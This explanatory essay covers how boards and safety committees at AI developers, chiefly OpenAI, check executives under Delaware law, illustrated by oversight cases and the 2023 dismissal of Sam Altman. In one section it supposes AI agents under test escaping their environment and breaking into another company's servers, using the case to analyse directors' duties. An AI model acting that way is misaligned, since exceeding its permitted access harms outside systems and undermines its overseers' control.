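# Board oversight and compliance committees in AI companies, and unilateral drift by executives

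## How boards and compliance committees are meant to check executives

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Directors usually meet only a few times a year and leave daily management to executives, above all to a chief executive whom they choose and can dismiss. Boards hand some of their work to committees, small groups of directors who look closely at one matter, such as the accounts, executive pay or risk.

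At companies that develop artificial intelligence, boards are also meant to hold executives to safety commitments. Since 2023 OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and others have published safety frameworks, which are policies on what safeguards a model's capabilities require and who decides. These three companies promised in their frameworks to pause development and release if their safeguards fell short. Schuett (2023) observed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. Executives also answer for revenue, fundraising and the race with competitors. Directors are supposed to be far enough removed from those pressures to insist that the company keep its promise. Whether they can do so when executives, investors and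 staff all want to proceed depends a good deal on legal and organisational detail.

### Who appoints directors, and what a board can do

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) gives those powers to someone else. Directors normally decide by majority vote at a meeting. They can act without a meeting only if they all consent in writing, so a lone dissenter can force the board to discuss a decision but usually can't block it.

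A board's most important power over an executive is dismissal. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy. A board can also reserve a policy for its own approval, so that executives may draft it but cannot adopt or change it alone. Executives decide on policies the board has not reserved. Section 220 of the Delaware code also gives each director the right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to the director's role. That right helps a director who already suspects something and knows which record to ask for.

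Shareholders normally elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any of them without giving a reason. Whoever holds that majority therefore controls the board indirectly. Founders often secure it with supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. If a company has 100 shares and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 votes and the other shareholders have 90.

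Delaware law also lets a company give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company hold such a class and use it to elect part of the board. At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation hires and fires the directors of the business, as jeanne-s (2026) explained in a blog guide to the two companies.

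The term "independent director" usually means someone with no job at the company and no business or family tie likely to sway her judgement. But a director may meet every formal test of independence and still owe her seat to the founder whose votes elected her.

### Committees, and bodies that resemble them

A board committee has no powers until the board grants them. Under the Delaware Code, a board may designate a committee of one or more directors, and the board's resolution or the company's bylaws set how much of the board's authority the committee may use, up to nearly all of it. The committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve matters that the statute requires to be submitted to shareholders, other than the election or removal of directors. Boards usually write the grant down in a committee charter, which sets out who sits on the committee, what it must see, what it may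 decide, and whether it can hire its own advisers.

The statute would allow a board to give a safety committee a binding veto over every model release, or to create a committee with the same name that only receives briefings. If the board grants a power by resolution, it can ordinarily withdraw it by resolution too, unless the bylaws or an outside commitment, such as an agreement with a regulator, prevent it.

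Companies also have management committees, made up of executives or staff. These committees get their authority from the chief executive, who can ordinarily overrule them, replace their members or dissolve them. An advisory council is weaker still, because its outside experts only offer opinions, which the company can reject, often without explaining why. A "compliance committee" checks whether the company follows laws, orders and its own policies, and its members can be either directors or managers. The name doesn't show which, so a reader has to find out who appoints the members and whom they can overrule.

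OpenAI has two safety bodies with confusingly similar names. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional body that evaluates risks and makes recommendations to leadership. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), formed in May 2024, is a committee of directors that oversees major model releases. The SAG may also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence before it, but it weighs their opinion with everything else and can set it aside.

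### One model release, from the tests to the board

OpenAI has published enough about its procedure for a reader to follow a release from start to finish. The main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It may soon be replaced, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model named Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability, "Critical". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, keeps the same bodies in place. Staff carry out a safety review at each stage, may take their determinations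 to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and work under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

Before a release, testers run automated evaluations on every model that the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the evidence is thin, the SAG can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. Important information can be missed at this stage even if nobody lies. The framework covers a release only if it could plausibly cross a danger threshold that earlier safeguards do not address, and a team that thinks its model could not do so may never write a report. The SAG rules on ambiguous cases, but only if somebody brings them. Testers can also fail to discover everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Schuett added that the people who evaluate a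 model are often those who built it, and they may play down results that would delay it.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, so no single team had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for each area all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that responsibility is divided by subject, but they disagree on whether one team still covers all the subjects. This matters to a board because someone has to combine the separate assessments before anyone can report the overall risk.

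The SAG then reviews the tests and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reads a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others, but it has no veto. OpenAI has stated that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or a person he designates appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, described the SAG as helping both OpenAI's leadership and its board of directors prepare for safety decisions, whereas under the 2025 version its recommendations go to leadership.

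The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The framework allows him to reject the SAG's advice. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and to publish its reasons for each major release, though it may redact them to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, and can report suspected violations. A determined employee could therefore learn that the chief executive overrode the group, but these provisions do not ensure that a director would.

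In many large companies, the next check would be an internal auditor. Internal audit is a team, independent of management, that tests whether controls work and reports to the board. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that account. An auditor could sit in on the SAG's meetings, interview the testers and compare the Capabilities Report with the raw results. Executives could still obstruct the auditor by withholding access, or win her over, a danger Schuett acknowledged. OpenAI's framework has no such step. The audits it mentions concern security controls, and the assessments of those controls go to leadership. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document for Californian and European law, adds "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" but does not place the reviewers outside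 management.

The SSC oversees these decisions, though the framework describes its part only briefly. OpenAI will give it "visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require reports from leadership as needed for the board's oversight. The framework sets no date by which the committee must see a report and makes no release wait for its vote. If the committee does nothing, the model goes out. (The committee can also halt a release under terms that, according to jeanne-s, the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated during OpenAI's restructuring. The 2025 framework does not mention that power.)

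The committee gets most of its information from the people it oversees. Schuett noted that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, which lowers the personal risk of believing them. The State of Delaware still expects directors to read what management gives them critically.

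The full board is the last check, and it "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Reversal is most useful before a model is released. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though this angers customers and breaks products that rely on it. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them.

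### Unilateral drift and authorised revision

Unilateral drift happens when executives move a company away from its stated commitments without the approval, or even the knowledge, of the body meant to check them. It takes three forms, each of which leaves a different kind of evidence.

The plainest breach is acting without a required approval, for example when a chief executive launches a model that the committee voted to hold back, or signs a contract that only the board may approve. Minutes and dates can prove it. But this kind of breach is possible only where a rule requires approval. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a chief executive who releases a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has not skipped a required approval. A company with few approval rules will therefore show few breaches of this kind, whatever its executives do.

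Withholding information from the board is harder to detect. Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, the chief executive overrules it, and the committee receives a summary saying only that the group "reviewed" the model. The committee raises no objection, and the record makes it look as if oversight took place. Outsiders tend to find out only when an employee talks, a court orders disclosure or something goes wrong.

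Executives can also change a policy in practice without changing its text. They may shorten the tests, read "plausible chance" narrowly, or not replace the staff who did the work when they leave. Schuett warned that developers might comply with their frameworks only superficially. The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how difficult such cases are to judge. Reorganising staff is ordinary management, but it would become drift if it made the evaluations that OpenAI has promised less thorough and the committee did not know. The published accounts do not show whether either was the case.

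An authorised revision also weakens a commitment, but through the proper procedure and with the board's approval. Under its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI will halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If executives kept training such a model and specified the safeguards afterwards, that would be drift, but if they first persuaded the board to replace the rule, it would be an authorised revision. The risk to the public might be the same in both cases, but in the second, identifiable directors would have made a decision for which others can hold them to account.

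OpenAI's own procedures fall between these cases. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive then decides through the normal process. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff will present material updates to the SSC "for oversight" and publish them, with justifications, within 30 days. This rules out making material changes secretly, but the committee doesn't have to consent to them. Anthropic's policy was stricter on this point when Schuett described it, because the board had to approve updates.

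OpenAI may lower its safeguards without revising its policy if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. An executive who cites the competitor's release but skips these conditions is drifting from the policy rather than applying it.

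### What a committee needs in order to enforce anything

To stop a release that the chief executive has already approved, a committee needs information, legal authority, independence, and the ability to survive the consequences of using its power.

The committee needs information before the release, and at least some of it has to come from someone the chief executive does not control. That could be an internal auditor, an outside evaluator or an employee with a protected way to reach directors. Delaware law requires boards to set up some reporting system for central risks (the oversight duty), but a system that runs entirely through management can meet this duty and still leave the committee without the information it needs.

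A committee's legal authority depends on the wording of the charter, resolution or agreement that grants it, and on who can revoke it. A right to veto decisions is stronger than a right to review them. A rule that no release goes ahead without a vote is stronger still, because the release is blocked until the committee votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted the form of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A refusal that loses the company money therefore isn't necessarily a breach of the directors' duty, but the law doesn't oblige them to refuse.

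A director's independence depends on who controls their seat and where their income comes from. Committee members have reason to hesitate to challenge an executive if a founder's votes alone can remove them, or if most of their wealth is in the company's shares. A chief executive who sits on the full board votes on whether to reverse their own decisions, unless they recuse themselves.

A committee can have all of this and still fail to check an executive, because staff may threaten to leave, investors may withhold money, and shareholders may replace the directors. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, but it reinstated him within days under pressure from investors and employees. A company can absorb a month's delay to one model more easily than the dismissal of a founder. A committee with a limited power like this, and some practice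 in using it, is probably in a stronger position than a board whose only real sanction is too drastic to use.

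## What Delaware law requires directors to monitor

Delaware's oversight duty, which lawyers also call the Caremark duty after the case that established it, requires directors to try to stay informed about central risks and to respond when they learn that something is going wrong. But directors have no general obligation to use the board's legal power to stop a chief executive. Shareholders enforce the oversight duty through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company.

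### The duty to have a reporting system

Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and it paid roughly $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders tried to recover the money from the directors, though there was no evidence that the directors had known of any crime. A 1963 Delaware Supreme Court decision seemed to protect them, because it held that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect.

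In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996), who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, read that precedent narrowly. He accepted that directors may assume their employees are honest, but wrote that they must also try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that will bring them the information they need in time. He left the system's level of detail to the directors' judgment.

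Allen was only deciding whether to approve a settlement of claims he thought were extremely weak. The directors paid nothing, and the company promised to set up a Compliance and Ethics Committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, that would meet at least four times a year. Allen considered this a very modest gain, partly because the board already had a working compliance committee. In February 1993, an outside auditor had reported to the board's ethics committee that it found no material weakness in the company's controls. The first indictment came eighteen months later.

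Allen also distinguished bad decisions from inattention. If directors consider a question and decide it badly, the business judgment rule has a judge ask only whether they acted in good faith and followed a rational process, even if the judge thinks the result "stupid" or "egregious". The oversight duty covers losses from something the board never considered, but directors breach it only through a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. Allen argued that such a demanding test helps companies recruit qualified directors.

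In *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the oversight standard from *Caremark* (1996). Directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to put any reporting system in place, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders usually plead the second kind of breach as a "red flags" claim, which the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) describes as an allegation that the system produced warnings and the directors did not respond. For either kind, the shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

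Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause. Holland classed a conscious failure of oversight as disloyalty, so the clause does not cover it. Directors who were merely slow, gullible or badly organised are unlikely to have to pay damages, because oversight liability requires bad faith.

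*Stone* shows that directors can avoid liability even when a company's compliance controls fail. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions, after some of them had unwittingly opened accounts for a Ponzi scheme. The federal agency that polices money laundering concluded that the bank's compliance programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The court still dismissed the shareholders' claim because the directors had made an effort to oversee compliance. AmSouth had a compliance department of nineteen professionals, the officer in charge briefed the board every year, and the board's audit committee oversaw the programme quarterly.

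### Blue Bell and "mission critical" risk

The directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, could not show a comparable effort. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, then had to accept an investment that diluted existing shareholders. One of them sued, and *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) let the case proceed.

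The warnings went back years. Inspectors had found dripping condensation and poor hygiene from 2009 onwards, and the company recorded five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Executives knew, but the board's minutes show no discussion of listeria until after the first recall. The shareholder had obtained those minutes before suing, and from them Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, drew up a list of what was missing:

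- a board committee that dealt with food safety;
- a process that required management to keep the board informed of food safety practices, risks and reports;
- a schedule for the board to consider those risks, for example every quarter;
- any sign in the minutes that management had passed on the warnings it received;
- regular discussion of food safety at board meetings.

What management did pass on was good news, such as word that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

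The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that regulators inspected its plants, and that executives reported regularly on operations. Strine replied that all of this took place at the management level. Executives mention operations at almost every board meeting at any company, so if that satisfied the duty to monitor, the duty would be "a chimera". At this stage he had to take the shareholder's factual claims as true. He held only that they supported an inference of bad faith, which entitled the shareholder to gather evidence, and he did not find the directors liable.

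Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell. The company made essentially one product, customers would stop buying it if they doubted it was safe, and the law regulated that safety closely. A mission critical risk is, roughly, a compliance risk so central to the business that directors cannot plausibly claim they left it to others, though there is no precise test. Directors do not have to guarantee the outcome. Strine said he was not examining how well a board's monitoring system worked, and he noted that shareholders usually lose once they have to concede that a relevant committee or a regular reporting protocol existed.

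### Boeing, McDonald's and the limits of shareholder suits

Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the Court of Chancery found that the complaint adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that the court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, which the legal news site JD Supra called "staggering". Because the case settled before trial, no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

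In January 2023, in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, the court confirmed that officers owe a duty of oversight as directors do, according to Millard, Frank and colleagues in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*. It let a claim go forward that David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of personnel, had consciously ignored red flags. This may be the most useful of the rulings for unilateral drift, because an officer who sees a serious warning in his own area and hides it can breach the duty even if the directors have done nothing wrong.

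But the court dismissed the whole suit five weeks later, on 1 March, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The case against the directors failed because the shareholders had not alleged facts that suggested bad faith, as JD Supra explained. The case against Fairhurst failed for a different reason, demand futility, according to Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive from Potential Caremark Liability* (2023).

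A claim against an executive belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Shareholders can take over only if the board wrongly refuses their demand to sue, or if they show that a demand would be futile because too few directors could decide impartially. One way to show futility is that the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Suppose a chief executive hides a failed safety test from an honest and attentive board. Those directors have done nothing to be sued for, so they can probably decide impartially whether to sue him. If they prefer to keep him and not sue, the shareholders' suit ends.

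Directors' personal loyalty to an executive can allow a shareholder suit that would otherwise be blocked. In *Marchand*, the shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors before he could sue Blue Bell's executives, and the lower court had counted seven. Chief Justice Strine added W. J. Rankin, a retired finance chief. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981, and the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but Strine thought suing someone was much harder than voting against him. The same reasoning could matter at an AI company whose directors owe their careers to its founder.

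Shareholders also need documents to plead facts in this detail. Since March 2025, the Delaware Code has largely limited what they can inspect to formal records, such as minutes and the papers a board received. These records are enough to prove that a board never discussed a risk, but they are much less useful for finding out what executives kept from the board, because that evidence is likely to be in emails and chat messages.

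### An AI developer whose agents break into outside systems

None of these cases concerned AI, so lawyers have to work out by analogy what an AI developer's board must do. Suppose a frontier developer is testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and some of them get out of the test environment and break into another company's servers. If the developer sells little besides its models, keeping control of them is about as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. A court might need more persuading that control is central at a company like Google or Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising.

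Under Strine's list, a sound reporting system would include a committee responsible for overseeing what AI agents do, regular discussion of the subject, and a rule that executives must report any escape or unauthorised access within a fixed time. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no such deadline, but the company's Safety and Security Committee would probably still be enough to defeat a claim that it had no reporting system.

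Board committees that oversee AI are spreading beyond AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reported that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards had delegated AI oversight to a specific committee. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) argues that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI Safety Committee, which some now lack. Directors could then cite the committee as the standard defence to an oversight claim, unless the statute specified what the committee had to see and do.

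The break-in becomes a red flag for the board once directors hear of it. A regulator's letter would also count, as would test results in which agents kept probing systems they had no permission to enter. A general worry that advanced AI is dangerous would almost certainly not count, because it identifies no particular failure. After a warning, judges ask whether the directors honestly tried to deal with it. If the directors demand an explanation, order changes and check on progress, a claim will probably fail even if the agents break in again. If they only note the report and a second break-in follows, they are closer to Boeing's directors in the months between the crashes. If executives never told the directors about the break-in, they have not ignored a warning, and shareholders would have to argue that the company had no real reporting system or sue the executives.

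Break-ins at least resemble the misconduct in the cases that shaped the duty, because unauthorised access to a computer is generally a crime. But the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access, so it is unclear who has broken it if no human intended the attack.

Directors are even harder to hold liable for harm when the company broke no law, as when a developer lawfully releases a model with weak safeguards and a stranger uses it to cause a disaster. Allen tied directors' liability to losses from "non-compliance with applicable legal standards", and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risk. Strine cites the dismissal of an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Shareholders could cite Strine's statement that directors must also monitor a company's operational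 viability and financial performance. But he requires a system for "central compliance risks", and a risk that no law addresses fits that description poorly.

A board that hears the safety team's objections and votes for release anyway has made a business decision, which puts it in a stronger legal position than a board that hears nothing. But a board can't decide to break the law. Holland counts an intent to violate the law as bad faith, and shareholders accused Facebook's directors of something close to that in a suit over users' privacy. This rule gives some legal weight to safety frameworks, which began as voluntary promises, because California's 2025 statute on frontier models requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An executive who departs from one may therefore be creating the kind of legal risk that directors must monitor.

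Derivative suits are also poorly suited to harm that falls on outsiders, because they recover only what the company lost. If a developer's AI agents wreck someone else's servers and the developer pays nothing, its shareholders have little to claim, however serious the damage.

### What public benefit corporation law adds

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. It does not specify how much weight each should get.

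Under the code, directors satisfy their balancing duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This protects a board that gives safety very little weight as much as one that delays a profitable model. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies the company's clause exempting directors from damages, so directors will rarely owe damages for it.

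Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they hold enough stock. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares, which is about $10 billion of stock if the company is worth $500 billion. Investors with holdings of that size usually want the product released, so they are unlikely to complain that the board cared too much about profit. At a listed company, the threshold is the lesser of 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, which many pension funds could meet on their own. These thresholds apply only to suits over the balancing duty, so a shareholder with a single share can still bring an ordinary oversight claim.

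Members of the public cannot ask a court to make the directors of a public benefit corporation pursue its stated benefit, even though the benefit is meant for them. Under the Delaware code, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue for that injury under other laws. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require publication. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act for the public, through powers that rest on its non-profit parent and the terms of its restructuring.

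## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

Under Delaware law, directors' duty of oversight includes acting when they learn that something is going wrong. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors concluded that they could no longer believe what Sam Altman, the chief executive, was telling them, and they dismissed him. No shareholder could overrule them, but four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats.

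### A nonprofit board in charge of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can outperform humans, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors and pay for research. This "capped-profit" company limited the returns investors could earn, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it.

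As Time explained, the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. That left them freer than the directors of a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business took later. Investors could not vote to replace OpenAI's directors. In its statement on the dismissal, the board also stressed that the independent directors held no equity in the company (OpenAI, 2023).

The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other three directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

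Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, although it had invested $13 billion in the company (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*) and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews and is retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, along with access to its weights. Most employees had signed new contracts with equity after the 2019 reorganisation, which gave the people who built the models a large personal stake in the company's commercial success, while the independent directors had none.

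According to Hao, the board depended largely on Altman's reports and each director's personal contacts for information. OpenAI had once held office hours at which employees could talk to directors, but these lapsed during the pandemic.

### How four directors came to vote against Altman

In 2020 Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, and several colleagues separately took their doubts about Altman to the directors. They left at the end of that year and founded Anthropic.

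Sutskever described his part in the dismissal on 1 October 2025, when lawyers questioned him under oath for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several of them then left the board in quick succession, for different reasons.

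Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was meanwhile telling Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. In one case, Murati and Sutskever had agreed how to divide responsibilities between Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another research leader. She asked Altman to keep to the plan when he spoke to Pachocki, but Pachocki came away with a different account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati repeated the general complaint in recorded testimony that year and added that Altman had at times deceived her.

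The directors considered milder measures. Toner suggested giving Altman specific goals and reviewing them after twelve months, but Sutskever expected him to meet the goals and keep managing the same way. They also discussed taking Brockman off the board.

Altman then fell out with Toner over a research paper. She had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, which criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude, as The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI* recounts. Altman thought such criticism was especially harmful to the company coming from a sitting director. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave. According to Hao, Altman also told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner out, but when Sutskever asked that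 director, she denied it and said she had not even read the paper. If Altman did misreport her opinion, the directors could not rely on him even to tell them what their own colleagues thought.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints. He sent them a 52-page memo, in which he accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", and a similar memo about Brockman. He recalled that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He thought dismissal was the right response. He did not show Altman the 52-page memo because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear", and he sent it in a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

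### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati of their decision and asked her to become interim chief executive. She accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to other executives and to Microsoft. The directors did not raise their concerns with Altman first because they expected him to use any warning to stop them.

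The next day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement would follow. In its public statement, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. He resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three further departures, including Pachocki's.

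About two hours after the announcement, at an all-staff meeting, Murati read out a question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he could not give details. He later testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker*, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". His phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. In one call, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality," though Altman does not recall saying this.

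OpenAI's executives soon took Altman's side. They told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, which would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This was an arguable reading of the OpenAI board's duty, though directors of an ordinary company could hardly say the same. Employees whose jobs and equity were at stake had little reason to accept it. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

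That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute notes that Toner has disputed his account of these talks.

On Sunday 19 November Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive. Murati had been campaigning for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. OpenAI's employees now had another possible employer, and more than 700 of them signed a letter threatening to resign. Particle News' *Musk and Altman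 trade new blows* puts the number at roughly 738, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts it at more than 750. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman regained his board seat the following March. *Time* attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capital investors and staff with valuable equity in the company, which was then worth more than $80 billion.

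### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner first gave the public detailed examples on a podcast in May 2024. More came out in 2026, when Musk's suit went to trial. She testified about the "pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), and stressed that there was no single cause.

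Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty as a whole. Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

The best-known example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on the podcast that the directors had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the claim under oath and added that she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked for clarification and reported in *OpenAI* that Altman had withheld the information but had not lied about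 it.

OpenAI's managers may have thought the launch too minor to mention. By Hao's account, they built the product in about two weeks by adding a new interface to an existing model, after hearing that Anthropic might soon release a chatbot. Anthropic had no such plan. A similar rumour about Google had persuaded OpenAI's safety team to stop resisting the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Toner did not allege that Altman had skipped a required approval, so if this was unilateral drift, it consisted of executives not informing the board. The launch changed OpenAI from a research laboratory into a consumer business, and its directors had no chance to discuss it beforehand.

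In the extract posted as *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Mowshowitz also reported that Altman had withheld this, without lying about it. He thought it meant that Altman was not independent and that OpenAI had been wrong to claim an independent majority on its board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked why Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect interest.

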